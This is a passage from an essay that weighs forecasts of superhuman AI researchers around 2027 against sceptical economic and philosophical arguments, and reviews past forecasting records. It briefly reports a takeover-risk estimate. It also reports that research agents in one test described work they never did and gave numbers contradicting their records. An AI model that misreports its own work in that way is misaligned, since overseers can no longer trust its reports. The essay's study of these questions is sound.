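February 2027 is the least trustworthy date. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of so much acceleration by November. Either the world is following one of the model's rare fast paths, as filtering assumes, or something in the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

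A simple model by Davidson gives superintelligence in about a year, and therefore SAR in 2027. The model applies only if better software can sustain an intelligence explosion by itself, which is disputed.

### How much the agreement between methods is worth

Most of these dates fall within a year of one another, but the methods share much of their evidence. The research-taste calculation is a simplified version of the group's full model, and both use METR's estimate. Two other methods rely on what Anthropic or its staff report about their own work. A mistake about Anthropic could therefore shift several dates at once.

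Tadepalli suggests one such mistake, which is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration but didn't rule out faster growth in experiment compute. When researchers become more productive, a sensible company gives them more computing power to test their ideas. If Anthropic had increased experiment compute at twice its usual rate, progress would have been about 1.24 times as fast even if AI had helped no more than before. AI's contribution would then be well below 1.7.

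This weakens the case for the February date most, because the filter depends directly on the 1.7 figure. It weakens the research-taste estimate less, because that estimate projects the recent pace forward regardless of what caused it. To sustain that pace, though, the company would have to keep increasing its experiment compute.

Google DeepMind's recovery also fits the forecast poorly. Tadepalli had stopped counting it among the leaders because Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to have better models to use in their own research. By November its newest Gemini models were competitive again. If AI assistance were already the main driver of progress, a company with weaker assistants should have fallen further behind.

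### The result and its condition

Taking all the methods together, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027. They give top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

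The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the forecasters are urging the industry to pause. If companies or governments took that advice, 2027 could pass without an SAR and the forecast would be untested. It would be wrong only if there were no such slowdown and 2027 still passed without an SAR.

The prediction about TED-AI needs more support than the prediction about SAR, because a system that has taken over AI research still has to become better than the best lawyers, doctors and engineers. In the AI Futures model, faster AI research would also reach this milestone. Tadepalli objects that METR's evidence covers only the automation of AI research, not this further step, which may depend on collecting data from other professions.

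### Christiano, Patel and Mowshowitz

Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, reached a similar view. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. He meant AI so much better than people at almost everything that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling it. That is a higher bar than TED-AI, so his estimate may be less cautious than it looks beside the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 per cent.

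Christiano also put the chance of AI taking over in the next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026). That estimate is lower than his figure for superintelligence partly because companies might slow down. He would put the risk significantly higher if they went ahead at full speed without precautions.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed him, expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work. For a year and a half he has argued that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. His forecast is therefore compatible with the fact that many people find AI disappointing at their own jobs.

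In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at not far under 50 per cent. Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if companies did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to an SAR at the end of 2028. Mowshowitz welcomes forecasts with shorter timelines but warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and also asks why so many people needed METR's report before they believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace.

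Mowshowitz is cautious partly because small changes in how fast something accelerates can greatly change when it arrives. In Kokotajlo's coding example, a doubling time of three and a half months instead of five brings automated coding forward by about six months, and a doubling time of eight months delays it by more than a year. A few months of noisy data can't easily distinguish between these doubling times.

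The disagreement with some sceptics is also smaller than their median forecasts suggest. Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Both think even a 20 per cent chance requires a serious plan.

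### What the mathematical results add

All these forecasts require AI to have good new ideas as well as carry out other people's. The best evidence that it can comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast way to do it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

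Aaronson describes other OpenAI results from the same period. One is a proof that randomness adds no power to computations that use very little memory. Another gives ways to multiply n-digit whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. The mathematician David Harvey wrote in an October note on the algorithm that people had widely believed n log n to be the best possible. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

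OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) suggests that AI could conceivably bring a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model.

These results make it hard to argue that AI can only recombine what people already know. But they come from fields where answers can be checked, so a system can try a thousand approaches to a proof, discard every one that fails and still end up with a proof that is certainly correct. People had also chosen the most famous problems long before, so solving them shows that AI can find original answers, but is much weaker evidence that it can judge which questions are worth asking.

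Only some results in AI research are easy to measure. A researcher can measure how well a model predicts text or how fast a program runs, and AI should improve quickly at tasks like these. It is harder to tell whether a model with a better score is more useful in the world or has learned to exploit the test.

ronbodkin's version of the AI Futures model separates these two kinds of judgement. Choosing small experiments whose gains will carry over to large models gives clear feedback, so AI's skill at it improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, as the group assumes. Judging whether those gains have real value improves by only half a standard deviation. With the faster rate for both, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. With the slower rate for judging real value, it arrives in February 2029. The slower rate is ronbodkin's assumption, but the comparison shows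 how much of the case for 2027 depends on AI improving as quickly at work that nobody can easily mark.

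## The case that it is decades away or will not come

Many sceptics think AI will stall on work that is hard to check, or that people will be slow to use it. Some expect very powerful AI within a few years but think the economy and daily life will take decades to change. Others doubt that machine intelligence will ever far surpass human intelligence. These claims need different evidence. Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would support a forecast of slow economic change, but it would have no bearing on whether machines can keep designing better machines.

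### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the best-known argument for the slow view. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI in it as a tool whose effects depend on how people and institutions adopt it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so a normal technology can still be important. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, though they present this as the median outcome.

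Their reason is that a technology passes through several stages, each with its own speed limit. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as coding agents. Adoption depends on people and organisations deciding to use the products. In a July 2026 keynote, which the newsletter AI as Normal Technology published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan added a final stage, the slowest, in which organisations rebuild their work around the technology.

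Narayanan compares AI to the electrification of factories. A steam engine used to drive all the machines in a building through belts and gears, and owners at first just replaced it with electric power, which didn't work well. The benefits came when they realized that electricity could go anywhere on the floor and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. That took 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring, as well as new labour laws. Narayanan thinks the equivalent change has not really started for AI, even in software.

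Software also shows why a big gain in one task can bring a small gain overall. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If coding took no time and nothing else changed, the job would go only one and a half times as fast.

Unreliability also holds back adoption. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time is useful if it always succeeds on the same tasks, because a company can give it only those tasks. If it fails unpredictably three times in ten, someone has to check all its work. Narayanan's team found that the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

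Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and the *AI 2027* scenario. The gap has since narrowed on what happens inside the laboratories. In his keynote, Narayanan accepted that companies could achieve recursive self-improvement, but denied that this would automatically produce humanlike AI, an economic transformation or superintelligence. A cure for cancer, for example, would still need clinical trials, which can involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce a non-profit organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement to give early warning of it. They also want to study how drug testing could go faster, so they don't regard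 the delays as fixed.

Narayanan and the AI Futures Project could therefore both be right about 2027. An SAR could arrive that year and not visibly change the economy for a long time.

The main reply is that AI, unlike any earlier technology, could do the adapting itself. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 458* that AI may soon be able to develop its own successor, which would utterly transform the economy. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can acquire every human ability, including managing other AIs. If it can, a new company could organise itself around AI from the first day, so adoption would not have to wait for existing companies to change their habits. Narayanan answers that a world in which AI owns and runs companies would already be dystopian, however well the AI behaved, and that people should use politics to prevent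 it. But this gives little reason to expect that anyone will.

### What research agents still get wrong

Narayanan expects self-improvement to make models faster and more efficient, since those gains are easy to measure, but not more creative. Kapoor's team tested this by giving an AI system built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. The system had six days and $3,000 of computing for each. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese account of the experiment, the researchers who wrote the original papers scored the AI's papers two and one out of six.

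The engineering was good. The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, reviewed earlier work convincingly and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when a method failed, and left much of its time and computing power unused. Some researchers think tighter guidance from the surrounding software would fix part of this. Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have come out since.

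Other tests from the autumn had similar results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gains. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 135 follow-up papers on problems from American national laboratories. None met all the conditions the scientists had set, though this was a strict standard. More worryingly, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

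OpenAI's own figures show that the agents' abilities are uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reports that they finish without help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but fail three-quarters of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

These results support the distinction between work that is easy to check and work that isn't. They give less support to Narayanan's remark in July that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of human science, because the proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis came later that year. Narayanan had allowed for exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics, but these are two of the most famous problems in mathematics.

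### The weak-link argument

Suppose AI could do nine weeks of a ten-week project instantly, but nothing could speed up the remaining week. The project would go ten times faster, and no further improvement in AI could shorten it. Economists call the step that limits the pace a weak link.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to the whole economy. In simplified form, they suppose that total output Y depends on the output of n tasks:

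Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + Yₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3.

If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2 per cent of GDP. Infinite productivity in software would therefore raise GDP by only about 2 per cent if σ were 0.5, and by less if it were 0.3. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI takes over all the mental work people can do at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. Infinite productivity at all of this work would raise GDP by only 18 per cent.

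That figure depends heavily on its assumptions. With σ at 0.5 the gain is 50 per cent, and at 0.75 GDP more than triples. The calculation also holds the output of all other tasks constant, so it assumes that none of the office workers replaced by AI move to tasks that are weak links. In practice many would, and output would rise further.

The full model adds feedback. Automation helps people find new ideas, which improve the machines and lead to more automation. Jones and Tonetti run it at two speeds:

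| | Machines improve as in the economy at large | Machines everywhere improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly lead of machines over people in productivity growth | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Long-run result | Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant | Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

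The fast version is a singularity in the economists' sense, and it comes only about a decade after the date in Roodman's model. So weak links delay an explosion until machines can do almost everything, but they don't rule it out.

The slow version relies on measurements of past automation that Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when. If the true rate of automation was half the tool's estimate, the machines' lead in the economy as a whole could have been as small as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6.

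Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls it "distinctly possible" that AI will make growth accelerate, but he expects weak links to slow the acceleration. He points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times as productive. The title of Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises his forecast. Jones also warns that weak links may bring AI's dangers sooner while delaying its benefits. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system, because breaking one link can do great damage.

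Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks disagreement about weak links explains most of the gap between the economists' and AI companies' forecasts. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because it predicts earlier automation.

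Much depends on whether AI resembles past machines. A computer could invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still had to decide which matrix to invert. An AI that could also make that decision would remove that weak link. Others would remain, and Jones and Tonetti mention sitting up with a confused dementia patient, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten. These could hold back the economy for decades but not AI research, where the likely weak links are computing power and the time experiments take. The argument is therefore much stronger against an early economic singularity than against an early SAR.

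### Erdil's case for a longer wait

Ege Erdil takes explosive growth seriously but still gives a later date than the AI Futures Project. In 2023 he and Tamay Besiroglu, then both at the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the arguments for explosive growth. According to a commenter on Harris's summary of Thorstad's work, their main finding was that standard models predict an explosion once AI can replace workers, even if new ideas become harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu also listed obstacles, including regulation and people's reluctance to use systems they don't trust.

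In an April 2025 interview with Patel, they said that calling the coming change an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, trade and law, which all supported one another. They expect AI to transform the economy in the same broad way, through a huge build-up of chips, power stations, robots and data, which they think a few thousand AI researchers in a data centre could not replace by thinking alone.

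Erdil based his estimate on the history of AI. Since about 2012, each major new ability had followed a very large increase in the computing power used for training. He thought AI needed several more abilities of this kind, such as staying on course through long projects, before it could replace remote workers. But computing power could not keep growing so quickly for long, because its cost would soon be a noticeable share of the world economy. He therefore did not expect AI to be able to do all remote work until around 2045.

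Agents have progressed on longer tasks sooner than the pattern implied, which has weakened this argument. But Erdil's median estimate for full automation is still as late as 2040, and his argument that the rest of the economy has to grow along with AI doesn't depend on the date.

### From AI research to everything else

The AI Futures Project treats the step from SAR to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) as a further stage of AI research. Tadepalli points out that people with longer timelines usually dispute this step.

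An SAR could be brilliant at designing training methods and still have no data to train on in fields such as law, nursing and negotiation. AI research happens on computers that record the work, and the company already owns the code and the results. An AI that suggests a better training method can often learn within hours or days whether it works. A barrister, by contrast, may wait a year for a verdict and never find out which argument persuaded the jury. Much of what an experienced nurse or negotiator knows has never been written down. Someone would have to collect the data, and much of it would accumulate only as fast as cases and patients came along.

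Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but admits not having thought about it enough to take a firm position. Either way, METR's findings give people who expected progress to stop short of superintelligence no reason to change their minds.

One answer, from theahura, is to pay enough people to let AI companies record them at work, then train the next model on the recordings. This would probably work for jobs done on a screen, but it would take time and would capture people's actions better than their reasons. An SAR might also find ways to learn from far fewer examples. Such methods must exist, because people become good lawyers after seeing hundreds of cases, not millions. If an SAR found one, the shortage of data would matter much less, and the step to TED-AI could be short. Nobody has evidence yet on how hard such a method would be to find.

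### Thorstad's argument against a runaway

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. He doubts that they would then improve at an ever faster rate until they were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He thinks that such a strong claim needs very good evidence and that its supporters don't have it.

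One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get scarcer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 required an eighteenfold increase in research effort. He argues that AI researchers would face the same problem as human ones, because the easy discoveries would already have been made.

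But scarcer ideas alone can't rule out an explosion. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. If AI software became three million times as efficient, a company could run three million times as many AI researchers on the same hardware, which is far more than eighteen times the effort. An explosion depends on whether each improvement adds more research effort than the next one needs, which economists measure as the returns to research. In the discussion under Harris's summary, a commenter defending the paper agrees that diminishing returns are not decisive and describes them as one of five reasons for demanding a strong argument.

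Thorstad also argues that computers' abilities improve much more slowly than their hardware. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains.

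Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential depends heavily on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains the same number of points each year improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Without an agreed unit of intelligence, it is hard to say which kind of measure to use.

Bottlenecks are another of Thorstad's objections. As in the ten-week project, if a tenth of an algorithm can't go faster, the whole can speed up at most tenfold. One commenter replies that the ingredients of AI progress can often replace one another. A company short of data can use more computing power to generate some, or look for methods that need less. Such substitution makes a complete halt unlikely, but it can't help with steps that simply take time, such as building a chip factory.

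Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes other philosophers' arguments for a singularity. In 2010 David Chalmers argued that if a machine is, say, a tenth more intelligent than its predecessor, the machines it designs will improve by at least a tenth as well. His main support was that Alan Turing, with only a modest advantage in ability, had helped to create the computer. Thorstad objects that a single case from the first days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Anthropic's measurements are much better evidence, but they have a milder form of the same weakness, because they cover a short period at one company and the acceleration might not last through another thousandfold improvement.

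Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines the rate at which intelligence I improves as design effort divided by the difficulty of further progress. Bostrom supposes that human designers, working with constant effort, had been doubling the capacity of computers every 18 months. Steady doubling means that dI/dt is proportional to I, so difficulty must have been falling in proportion to 1/I. If the machine then does the designing, so that effort also grows in proportion to I, dI/dt becomes proportional to I² and growth is hyperbolic.

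Thorstad points out that the design effort was not constant, and that the doubling was in hardware, not intelligence. Correcting only the first point still leaves an explosion, because effort grew much more slowly than the number of transistors. The second point is a stronger objection, because if intelligence rises only a little with each doubling of hardware, the machine adds little to the design effort and growth need not accelerate.

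Even if Thorstad is right, the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 could still come true. He disputes the claim that machines will become hundreds of times more intelligent than people. TED-AI only has to be better than the best human experts, which might take no more than a few rounds of improvement.

### Walsh's objections

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but thought people might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves". He gave six reasons to doubt that AI would improve itself at a runaway pace.

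The results of 2026 have weakened one of Walsh's objections more than any other, and he considered it one of his strongest. He argued that being good at a task is different from being good at improving how one learns. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, he noted, but "The deep learning algorithms have not improved themselves." That is no longer true as it stands, because AI now does a substantial part of the work of improving AI. A weaker version of the objection survives, because the agents that Owen and Bye tested were still poor at inventing a new way to learn.

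Walsh also argued that speed is not intelligence, because a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. But speed does help a system that is already fairly capable, at least in fields such as mathematics where a computer can check the answers.

Walsh's objection about diminishing returns is still open. Suppose the first round of self-improvement makes a system 50 per cent more intelligent, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The system could improve itself for ever without becoming twice as intelligent as it was at the start. Researchers would have to measure real improvements to find out whether they shrink like this. The objections that human intelligence is not a special threshold and that intelligence may have a natural limit are also still open, though Walsh accepts that any limit could be well above the human level.

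The last objection, which Walsh raised, is that some problems are so hard that even a superhuman intelligence could not find good approximate solutions. AI has since strengthened this objection by proving the Unique Games Conjecture. The proof makes it almost certain that many optimisation problems are this hard. This limits what a superintelligence could accomplish, but it doesn't keep AI from overtaking people, who face the same limit.

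### Nordhaus's tests and the American economy in 2026

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic statistics. He reasoned that growth could take off if computers and other capital could easily replace labour. Productivity growth should then speed up, and the share of income going to the owners of capital should rise towards 100 per cent. He proposed several other tests, including whether capital was growing faster than output. Most of the tests came out negative on the data he had, and the few positive ones implied a wait of around a century.

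American productivity growth is still too slow to meet the test. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is close to the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the range for the past two years. It is much nearer to Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario than to their fast one, in which growth starts above 4 per cent. The figure doesn't rule out an SAR in 2027, because an SAR would at first affect only a few companies.

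Total output looks more dramatic. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, partly because of investment in AI, according to a November report by Axios. But building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI inside makes anyone more productive. One quarter also can't establish a trend, and even steady growth of 4.3 per cent would not be a singularity in the economists' sense. These figures do not yet show the singularity that Stripe told its investors began on 1 January 2026.

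The division of income does fit Nordhaus's prediction. The International Business Times reported in December that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of national income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI is only one possible cause, because employees' share also falls when companies raise their profits for other reasons. The change has also been slow. Jones and Tonetti estimate that capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023. At that pace it would reach 100 per cent in about 2170.

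## How dated predictions have fared and what experts expect

Forecasters have been predicting dates for superhuman AI since the 1960s, and some of those dates have passed. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000, but nobody built one. The thirty years Vinge allowed in 1993 ended in 2023, but his other window, from 2005 to 2030, is still open, partly because it spans 25 years.

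The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a second the human brain performs and calculated when computers would match it. In 1988 he arrived at 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same approach and arrived at the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls the method's record surprisingly good. But the late 2020s are not over, so for now that assessment rests mostly on the agreement between Kurzweil and Legg's predictions and the project's own.

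Kurzweil's shorter-range predictions are easier to check. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made in the 1990s for 2009, and counted 86 per cent as correct or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers judge Kurzweil's predictions independently. They found the predictions for 2009 about evenly split between right and wrong, and more than half of those for 2019 plainly false. Kurzweil may still be right about 2029 and 2045, but his own assessment is not enough to show that he is on schedule.

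### Forecasts of the last two years

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected within six months took between six and eighteen months.

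Company leaders fare much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September its editors had graded five well-known predictions and found one correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included predictions that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The two verdicts are compatible because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd counts it as nearly right. Five predictions chosen because they attracted attention are also a poor sample.

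Epoch AI examined a larger group, 421 people who had forecast AI progress in 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest. Their median guess for the best score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40 per cent, and the actual best score was 40.7. They expected a best score of 62 per cent on a cybersecurity test, but the top model reached 82. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, about half the true figure.

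About half of these forecasters thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They predicted the year's benchmark scores no better than those who gave later dates. Accurate predictions of next year's scores are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's long-range date is right. Two people can expect the same scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will replace workers, because they disagree about what the scores mean.

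### How the *AI 2027* forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project has an unusually complete record because its members publish their revised forecasts. They forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The term has many definitions, and they use it to mean TED-AI. The table gives the median forecasts of two members, Kokotajlo and Lifland. Each median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AGI will have arrived.

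| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | The group's members give a 35 to 65% chance before 2028 | (the same) |

The scenario's title has misled many readers. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time, 2027 was the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, but his median was already 2028. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and each later year a little less might not reach a cumulative 50 per cent until 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that the *Guardian* and other newspapers exaggerated the delay by comparing the old most likely year with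 a new median.

Kokotajlo still pushed his forecast back by two and a half years and Lifland by three and a half, partly because AI improved steadily in 2025 without any great leap. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes half the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by August 2025. Models did not reach it, although the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024. Kokotajlo broadly agreed with Greenblatt's reading and moved his median to the end of 2029.

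The bigger reason was that the group rebuilt its model. The version behind *AI 2027* assumed that AI would speed up research a good deal before it could do all the coding. The December 2025 version assumed a smaller speedup at that stage, which was the main reason its forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later. The group acknowledged that rebuilding the model had changed its views more than new evidence had.

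By April 2026 the predicted dates were moving earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They based these changes partly on new evidence that the latest models had kept to the faster trend, and partly on judgement. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

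In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at roughly 12 hours, compared with five hours for its predecessor from two and a half months earlier. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered the January forecast much too conservative.

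In August Lifland and colleagues added two more ways of estimating when coding would be automated, one based on coding uplift and one on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar answers. Kokotajlo's median became November 2027 and Lifland's January 2030. They also said explicitly that they were forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as the technology allowed. Earlier forecasts had been vague about this, so they aren't exactly comparable with the later ones. METR then estimated the speed-up at Anthropic, and in November the whole group decided that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

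### How the group marked its own scenario

*AI 2027* made many numerical predictions that its authors could later check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that the measurable quantities were progressing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, eight months of progress in the scenario takes a little over twelve months in reality. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in July. In August they put it at 70 to 90 per cent, depending on what they counted and how they averaged it.

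These averages combine very different results. In the scenario, AI solved 85 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Progress on time horizons kept pace with a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but was only two-thirds as fast as on the group's originally published graph, which contained an error.

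The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent came mainly from benchmarks and data-centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in the world. The measure closest to the scenario's central claim is how much AI speeds up AI research, and by the group's own figures, progress on it was 17 per cent of what the scenario predicted. A reply defending the scenario pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the forecast, and that customers presumably pay for something useful.

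By November, METR's estimate put AI's contribution to research speed ahead of the scenario, though in February it had been further behind than almost anything else. It had been behind partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Even so, either AI's contribution grew extremely fast during 2026 or at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

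Figures from inside OpenAI and Google suggest caution. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the task lengths in the scenario were more than a hundred times longer than those of the real research tasks that AI completes at these companies with 80 per cent success. The comparison is rather unfair, because the scenario's curve was about benchmark tasks, which are tidier than work inside a company. But an automated researcher would have to do that messier work, and Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

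### Responsive forecasters or a weak model

Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they get new evidence, and this group has done so in both directions and given its reasons. But the direction of a good forecaster's next revision should be hard to guess, because anyone who can tell that they will move the date earlier should do so now.

The early revisions fail this test. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going in the same direction would have been 1 in 16. Kokotajlo's median went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022 without ever moving later. Both seem to have reacted too slowly to what they were seeing. Lifland recalls that he used to discount early dates because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them.

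The model rebuilt in December 2025 is the strongest evidence that these forecasts are weak. Its main change was a lower estimate of how much AI would help with research before it could do all the coding. Eleven months later, METR estimated more help than even the original scenario had predicted, which was very unlikely under the rebuilt model. If METR is right, the original estimate was more accurate than the revised one.

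In the group's favour, its stated ranges have been wide. In August Lifland put the 10th percentile for automated coding at June 2027 and the 90th at October 2070, so the new forecast is well within what he had considered possible. Kokotajlo also has a good earlier record. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario of the following five years, which Astral Codex Ten describes as close to a reasonable, if garbled, history of the period. The blog's author helped to write *AI 2027*, so this is not an independent assessment. Kokotajlo considers *AI 2027* a harder test because it involves predicting an intelligence explosion as well as ordinary progress.

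Kokotajlo's median has moved two to three years in each direction within nineteen months, so it isn't reliable to the year. It is a good reason to prepare for an SAR in 2027, but it doesn't rule out 2031.

### Surveys and forecasting platforms

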